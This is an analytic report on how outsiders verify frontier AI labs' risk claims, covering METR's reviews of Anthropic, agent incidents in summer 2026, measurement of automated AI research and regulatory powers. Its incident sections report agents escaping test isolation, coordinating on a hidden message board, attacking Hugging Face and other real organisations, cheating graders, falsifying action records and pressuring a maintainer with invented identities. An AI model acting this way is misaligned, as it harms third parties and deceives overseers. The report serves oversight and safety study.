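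In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating. On 20 October METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's report on this risk. METR agreed with the rating, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

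METR therefore based its agreement mostly on means. Its criticism does not show that the models were misaligned, because reviewers need much less evidence to find a company's argument inadequate than to show that its conclusion is false.

A rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities can also go out of date quickly. A more capable model would need a new assessment even if its alignment training and the company's monitors were the same. If models gain the means for a robust rogue deployment, any argument that the risk is low will have to depend on motive and opportunity.

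### The incidents of summer 2026

Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July. On 23 July the company began searching its old test transcripts for attacks on real systems, because OpenAI had just disclosed one of its own.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

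Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve by permitted means. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they expected a grader to check how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about that grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

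The agents' reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. This undermines calculations of rare events that assume each run is independent. A test that runs agents one at a time might estimate how often an agent starts such a scheme, but it would miss how readily others join once they find it.

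OpenAI was not running its monitors for reading models' reasoning on these tests. The company calculates that the system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had studied the incident in detail by then. A team at OpenAI had also seen message board activity in late May, but those who led the security response in early July did not understand its significance. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

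Anthropic's search turned up three incidents. In August the company found a fourth, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. In all four, a Claude model working on an exercise built by the same outside partner reached the real internet through a misconfiguration and broke into systems belonging to other organisations. The models responded to the evidence around them in quite different ways:

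- Claude Mythos 5 explained away signs that its surroundings were real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. In most of Anthropic's reruns from that point, it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up eight times, but the test software would not let it.

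Anthropic initially judged the three known incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. After a longer study, it identified two forms of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempts to conceal evidence.

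AISI's incident in late July involved two of the same models. AISI had given seven models a security challenge, over 122 runs in total, and had deliberately switched on internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from these actions, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

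### What METR could confirm at OpenAI

METR's investigation at OpenAI was unusual because outsiders examined an incident while the company was still investigating it. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked there for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI first shared about 285 transcripts that it had selected with a keyword search. After the investigators pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI shared almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

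The investigators then checked how complete the records were. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An outsider can make this kind of check without relying on the company's description of its own data, although in this case the company had also supplied the messages.

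Other parts of the investigation remained uncertain. METR could not query the internal model that had driven the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its actions. These were obvious, small-scale trials, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated grader, not people, which is mildly reassuring about their motive but does not make the records more reliable.

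The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its work. They noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. They judged that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and it and METR agreed on seven questions. Six of these closely resembled questions from METR's July proposal on how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. The scope did not include three other topics from that proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those three probably matter most for predicting the next incident. METR acknowledged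 that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced its judgement calls while drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

METR's investigation of the Claude incidents has broader terms. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

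### What an incident can prove

When agents break into a real company, the evidence does not depend on how closely a test resembles a real attack. The incident proves that these models, in that configuration, would take harmful actions that no person had asked for. It also shows how the agents, monitors and staff perform together, which ordinary model tests do not. OpenAI could have tested its models for months without learning that an early warning would not reach the people who needed it.

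An incident gives much weaker evidence about how often similar incidents happen. Anthropic's first search found 6 harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high. The rates differ so much because AISI had switched on internet access for every run, whereas Anthropic's total included many runs in which the model may never have had a working connection or a reason to use it. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary work.

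Also, these incidents happened during tests in which the models had instructions to hack something and ran without some of the safeguards that protect the public versions. OpenAI later built a test of its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is a good reason not to assume that the public version would act the same way. The result is less reassuring about research models, which developers may run internally without those protections.

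An incident alone also cannot show why the models acted as they did. Anthropic tested one explanation by simulating a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in conditions that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating during training may make such attacks more likely. An outsider could investigate this only with access to training records.

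A company that reports no incidents may not have looked for them. The earliest of the Claude incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, but the company found them only when it searched. The two affected organisations that it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident involving Claude Opus 4.6. A later, much wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, which is much stronger evidence. But Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged, and a search of transcripts can't find what agents have removed from the record. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

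### How the incidents changed testing

The incidents showed that a capability test, which testers used to treat as a way of finding danger before it reached the public, can itself put outsiders in danger. A few days after METR's report, researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

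Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It has since introduced closer monitoring and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI no longer grants internet access by default. It is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and it now does more to check that each task has a permitted solution.

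These changes make tests safer, but some may make the results less informative. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. A closed network with a monitor that interrupts forbidden actions may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test. AISI hopes finer controls on network traffic will preserve most of the realism. Smaller testers may struggle to afford comparable controls, and if they can't meet a developer's requirements, they may lose access to the model versions most useful for assessing means.

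The incidents have given testers better material for studying motive, and Anthropic has added simulations of them to its standard pre-release checks. In simulated coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking through the limits of its test environment, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic thinks that removing flawed training tasks, which rewarded cheating, helped the newer models. Replays of the real transcripts gave less consistent results. Claude Opus 5 always held back on the next step when it started from the point where Claude Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, but it almost always went ahead from the equivalent point in the internal research model's transcript.

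## Automated AI research

How much AI speeds up AI research depends mostly on the company using it. The same model could speed up two developers by very different amounts, depending on how much work they give it, how much computing power they have for experiments and how well their staff check the results. Testing the model therefore gives an outsider only part of the evidence needed to verify a claimed speedup, and most of the rest is in the developer's records.

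The main worry about automated AI research is that its gains could compound. AI systems could find software improvements that lead to more capable systems, which could then find further improvements (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). Safety research might not keep up, because progress in safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to automate.

### Skill, share of work, productivity and pace

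People use "automated research" to mean at least four things: how skilled a model is at research tasks, what share of a company's work AI does, how productive each researcher is, and how fast the company's models improve overall. These can differ a great deal at the same company.

Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing goals. METR saw a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5, which focused on poorly chosen measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

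*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for August 2026. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development and at least collaborates on more than 90%. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result.

A large share of automated work does not guarantee a large gain in speed. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work go s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

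1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half of a job goes ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. By the same reasoning, if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, Anthropic would work about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

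The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Part of his reasoning is that if coding had been half the job, and every project still needed the same ratio of code to other work, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code the company produced. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The conclusion depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of the extra code may have gone into trying ideas that did not work.

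Overall pace can also lag far behind productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be for a company's models to improve twice as fast. Models improve through more training compute (computing power) and through better algorithms. If each had supplied half of past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast:

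0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' time. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that rate without more compute for experiments would take nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour would have to increase four to nine times, then raises this to perhaps ten times because the easiest improvements are found first. Her estimate, which she calls very uncertain, roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain, but staff may be poor judges of this.

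### Measures of automation

Chan and colleagues propose metrics to track how much companies have automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. An outsider could collect only a few of these metrics without the company's help.

| Measure | What it tracks | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skill | What models can do | Outsiders, for public models |
| Randomised human–AI comparisons | How AI's work compares with people's | Outsiders, for public models |
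| Researcher headcount | Whether the company still needs as many people | Outsiders, roughly, from public sources |
| Distribution of compute | How the company divides its computing power | Outsiders, roughly; precisely only from records |
| Staff surveys | How productive people think they are | Outsiders, if the company lets them ask |
| Researchers' time | Which tasks people still do | Needs company cooperation |
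| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much the company relies on AI judgement | Needs company cooperation |
| Capital share | How much research spending goes on equipment such as computers, not staff | Needs company records |
| AI permission lists | What agents may do | Needs company records |
| Reviews of past defects | How well oversight caught errors | Needs company records |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI undermines research or oversight | Needs company records |

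The measures that outsiders can collect on their own mostly cover models' skill or give rough estimates of a company's spending and staffing. Public models also lag behind the ones developers use internally. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, METR used a cut-down version of a public AI research contest, an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual reasoning, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

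Outsiders can still help with measures that need a company's cooperation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders design surveys and build time-tracking software for researchers, which would make answers from different companies easier to compare. They also warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. A fall in headcount, for example, might reflect automation or a shortage of money. Some trends would be more worrying together than alone, such as a company relying on AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-produced research.

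### Why people misjudge their own productivity

A METR trial in early 2025 gave good reason to distrust what researchers say when asked how much AI helps them. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to a later update on the research (METR, 2026).

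The slowdown finding is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. The developers' mistake about whether AI had helped or hindered them matters more now, because they made it even though they knew their projects and had just done the work.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

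The trial had become harder to run because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they might have to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. As a result, the data omit some of the largest gains from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took.

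METR has considered running shorter experiments with higher pay, using fixed sets of tasks, and assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Any of these would disrupt work at a frontier AI company, because some of its researchers would have to stop using its best tools.

Companies therefore tend to use surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what Anthropic's survey of staff productivity measured and recommends that a third party survey or interview the staff instead. An outside surveyor could write neutral questions and keep answers from managers. But respondents would still have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and the developers in the trial guessed wrong.

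### Anthropic's February case

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was therefore very low. The model had already saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument depended mainly on the opinions of 16 employees in an internal survey.

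METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim. The most important question asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% would have had to give the same answer as those who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen "unlikely", Anthropic could not have concluded that the chance was very low.

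Five employees initially chose higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected to Anthropic counting the missing answer as a no and expected the company to correct this. METR also thought that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

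The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the higher capability level in or out. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and an answer option for a chance below 1%.

Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument, because the argument ruled out only full automation. AI might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up enormously even though AI had not completely replaced any employee. METR also wanted Anthropic to explain why the automation of AI research should give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields.

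METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it had done so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Evidence from public use is available only after a model has been public for some time, so it would not help with a model that a company uses only internally.

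### From "not yet" to about twice as fast

By August Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research. A commentary on the new risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was less confident than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

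METR had read both versions by the time it published its November review, in which it accepted the low risk rating but thought the July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The public statement was not plainly false, since an estimate just below two is less than a factor of two. But readers who had seen the private estimate would have worried more about the threshold.

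### Inside access to Anthropic's data

METR published a separate, much deeper assessment on the same day, 5 November 2026. Its staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models for this assessment. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

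METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the real figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmark scores into one measure of capability. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

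The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how METR analysed the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and a drop to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR gives two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress at the time, making the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

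Anthropic's benchmarks were also becoming saturated, and many used tasks that a program or another model could mark. METR does not know how far the result extends to messier work. A company could speed up at producing models that pass tests more than it speeds up at producing models with good judgement.

Even so, inside access let METR include models that Anthropic had never released, dating each by when it became available to most employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. An outsider who watches only releases could therefore miss an acceleration for months.

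### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, even if AI was responsible for most of it a year later.

The 80% figure is easy to misread. It is a share of the extra speed, not of Anthropic's research or of its total progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that it implies AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast. If AI instead supplies 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, the answer is

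2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The uncertainty in METR's overall estimate matters much more than the choice between these calculations. The logarithmic calculation gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 if the overall factor is 1.3, and about 2.4 if it is 3. Both figures use the same 80%, which is itself a guess.

METR did not find that AI was improving itself without people. It understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon, and METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the following year.

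Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project call the assessment the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. They now expect that AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November was less than 4%. Because the assessment influenced the new forecasts so heavily, readers who cannot see METR's main evidence have reason to be cautious about treating them as independent support for its conclusion.

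### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, and METR quotes its explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A table in METR's report lists the kinds of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

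Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it poses a particular problem for testing automated AI research. The evidence that best explains why a developer has become faster is probably also the evidence that would most help its rivals speed up. Biological tests can use harmless materials, but there may be no version of a successful training method that is safe to disclose and still shows how much faster the company has become.

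Readers of the redacted report can see that AECI scores rose faster and how the estimate changes with the method. But according to Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. The details behind the finding that nothing obvious would slow the company down are also missing. Both conclusions matter a great deal for forecasting, and readers have to rely largely on METR's judgement for them.

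METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders estimate the distribution of compute, among other measures, from public sources, but such an estimate would be much less precise than company records.

METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR also acknowledged pressure not to criticise a company's redactions, because doing so could affect METR's future access.

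A second evaluator with the same access could analyse the same scores without knowing METR's answer, then compare the results to see whether METR's conclusion depended on how it chose to analyse them. The public still would not see the evidence, but would no longer have to rely on one team's interpretation of it.

### A threshold based on expectation

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the work and not from more compute or other inputs. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

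Anthropic said on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy counts either observation or expectation, so the statement doesn't establish whether current models had already met the threshold. Cotra interprets the METR assessment as showing that they had.

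The two comparisons also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, METR's baseline may be too fast, and the acceleration relative to the policy's baseline could be greater than METR's estimate. If progress was faster in some earlier period, the acceleration could be smaller than METR's estimate. An outsider would need the historical data and an agreed starting date to determine whether the estimate is too low or too high.

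An outsider can confirm that Anthropic made the statement, compare it with the wording of the policy, and later check whether the company took the steps the policy requires. Confirming the expectation is much harder, because it depends on what the company's leaders and researchers believe about models that may not exist yet.

Forecasts are easier to judge if the company records them in advance, with numbers and dates. During its assessment, METR saw forecasts of a future model's results, so an evaluator with continued access could compare them with the actual results. One wrong forecast would prove little, since an event with a 70% chance still does not happen 30% of the time. A series of forecasts could show whether the company's estimates were consistently too high or too low. But if Anthropic slows down because it expects to go too fast, the predicted acceleration may never happen, and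 the forecast may be impossible to score.

A company's motives also make some of these statements more believable than others. A developer that wants to avoid stricter safeguards has little reason to say falsely that it has crossed a threshold. But a developer about to sell shares may benefit from appearing to make rapid progress, although it risks legal trouble if it misleads investors. A company's statement that it does not expect to cross the threshold would deserve more suspicion than a statement that it has, and would be at least as hard to check.

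### Testing whether staff understand the research

Measuring the pace of research does not show when people have lost track of what AI is doing. Bodkin and colleagues argue that this could happen well before AI produces work that experts cannot understand, because it produces more than they have time to read. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. They also cite Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who said he barely looked at raw code any more.

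They propose a comprehension audit, which works somewhat like a thesis defence. An independent auditor chooses a significant piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The auditor studies it, then questions the people responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. Each key part must have at least one team member who understands it, but no one person needs to know everything.

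The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, but only good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings better than the field can. If the team fails, it must stop developing the work and delay any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem, though it can appeal. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release models and require it to roll back affected releases.

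This improves on many measures of automation because it specifies what should happen when the result is bad. For example, a report that AI leads 26% of a company's research does not establish whether 26% is too much. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to pay closer attention when they know an audit is possible. They cite an older experiment in which people checked automated decisions more carefully when they felt accountable for them.

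The auditors would need to work inside the company, with access to its code, experiments and staff, and have enough expertise to tell a real explanation from one that is merely fluent. Researchers could prepare by asking an AI model to explain the work to them shortly before meeting the auditors. That might give them genuine understanding, but only after they had accepted the results, too late to have guided the research.

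Sampling creates another difficulty. Suppose the people responsible fail to understand 5% of a company's contributions. If auditors choose 20 at random, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Auditors would need 59 audits for a 95% chance of detection. With fewer, they could still detect a widespread loss of understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to find, but they could easily miss a rare and dangerous mistake. They could instead focus on the most important work, but their estimate for the company as a whole would be less reliable.

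A team that passes an audit may still have missed a subtle flaw or deliberate sabotage. The audits are also least demanding where human knowledge is weakest, and nobody fully understands why a model behaves as it does. A team could explain every step of its training process and still not know whether the resulting model would act against people's wishes.

A more basic objection is that human understanding may not be the best safeguard. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become less error-prone than people, and that automated tools might oversee research more effectively or cheaply. If so, requiring staff to understand everything important could slow research without making it much safer. Bodkin and colleagues see the audits as a complement to such tools, which can monitor agents but do not determine when automation has gone too far. The case for human understanding is strongest while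 nobody can show that the AI doing the checking is trustworthy. If a company used a model to approve work done by copies of that model, it would have no independent way to discover a mistake they shared unless people understood the work.

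## What regulators could check

Invited evaluators see what a company agrees to share. A regulator can have the power to demand documents, fine the company for false answers or order a model off the market without the company's agreement. Few governments have such powers over frontier AI, and the strongest are in Europe. Legal powers also don't remove the technical limits of testing, such as saturated tests, which reveal little because models already score near the maximum.

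### Five kinds of check

A regulator that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on the developer's scores. It can establish that a model has an ability or that a safeguard fails. But it still has to trust that the developer provided the same version it uses, and a low score is as hard for a regulator to interpret as for anyone else.

Regulators can inspect documents, such as internal test reports and the records behind a release decision, to establish what the company knew and when. Penalties for false statements make lying riskier, but an honest record can still be wrong. While Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors, an inspector reading its records might not have found the gap, because the company apparently had not noticed it.

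A regulator can also compare what a company does with what it has promised in public. If the company promised to run a certain test before release, the regulator can determine definitively whether it did. This check doesn't show whether the promise was strict enough, and companies usually write their own promises. After Anthropic reworded its higher biological threshold in August, models that might have crossed the old version did not cross the new one.

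Regulators can investigate an incident to establish what a model did outside a planned test, and sometimes why nobody stopped it. But they will miss incidents that nobody notices or reports. Victims such as Hugging Face can help, since they don't depend on the developer's monitors to notice an incident.

Regulators could check physical facts, such as how many chips a company has, how much electricity they draw and how much computing a training run used. A large data centre is hard to hide, and these measurements don't depend on a model's honesty. But they don't show what the chips were doing or how dangerous the resulting model was.

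### The European Union

Unlike the American and British arrangements described here, the EU's AI Act expressly lets a regulator demand a model for testing. Under Article 92, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the company is complying. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, in particular after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

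The Commission can ask for access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. A company that refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. Under the Act's timetable, it could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

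These duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. A recital to the Act excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The Commission may therefore have had no authority over the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This gap is serious for loss of control and automated research, because much of the risk arises inside the company before anything goes on sale.

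Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means that a shortage of them weakens the requirement.

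The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It lists automated AI research as a capability that companies should consider when they look for risks, not as a systemic risk of its own, and its description of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems. So the Code fairly directly covers research that escapes human direction. It provides much less for the case where a company doubles its pace of research with people still in charge, unless the company itself identifies that as a further systemic risk.

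### Federal testing in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers only cyber-offence. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

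All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, which is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU Code sets as a minimum.

CAISI tests models under separate agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had new terms. In August, officials met technology leaders to settle the review process under the order. The review would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), and it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details. Leaving out open-weight models seems backwards for a pre-release test, because they can't be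 withdrawn after release, even though anyone can examine them then.

Controlling who may use a model gives the government more power than testing does. Earlier in the year it placed an export control order on Anthropic, and the company pulled its latest Mythos and Fable models, according to Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI then agreed to a request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that both companies' lists of early-access partners now need government approval, although the White House calls participation voluntary. A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test from a government that has just stopped a rival's release. That makes cooperation more likely, but it gives outsiders no standard for judging whether the government was right to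 intervene.

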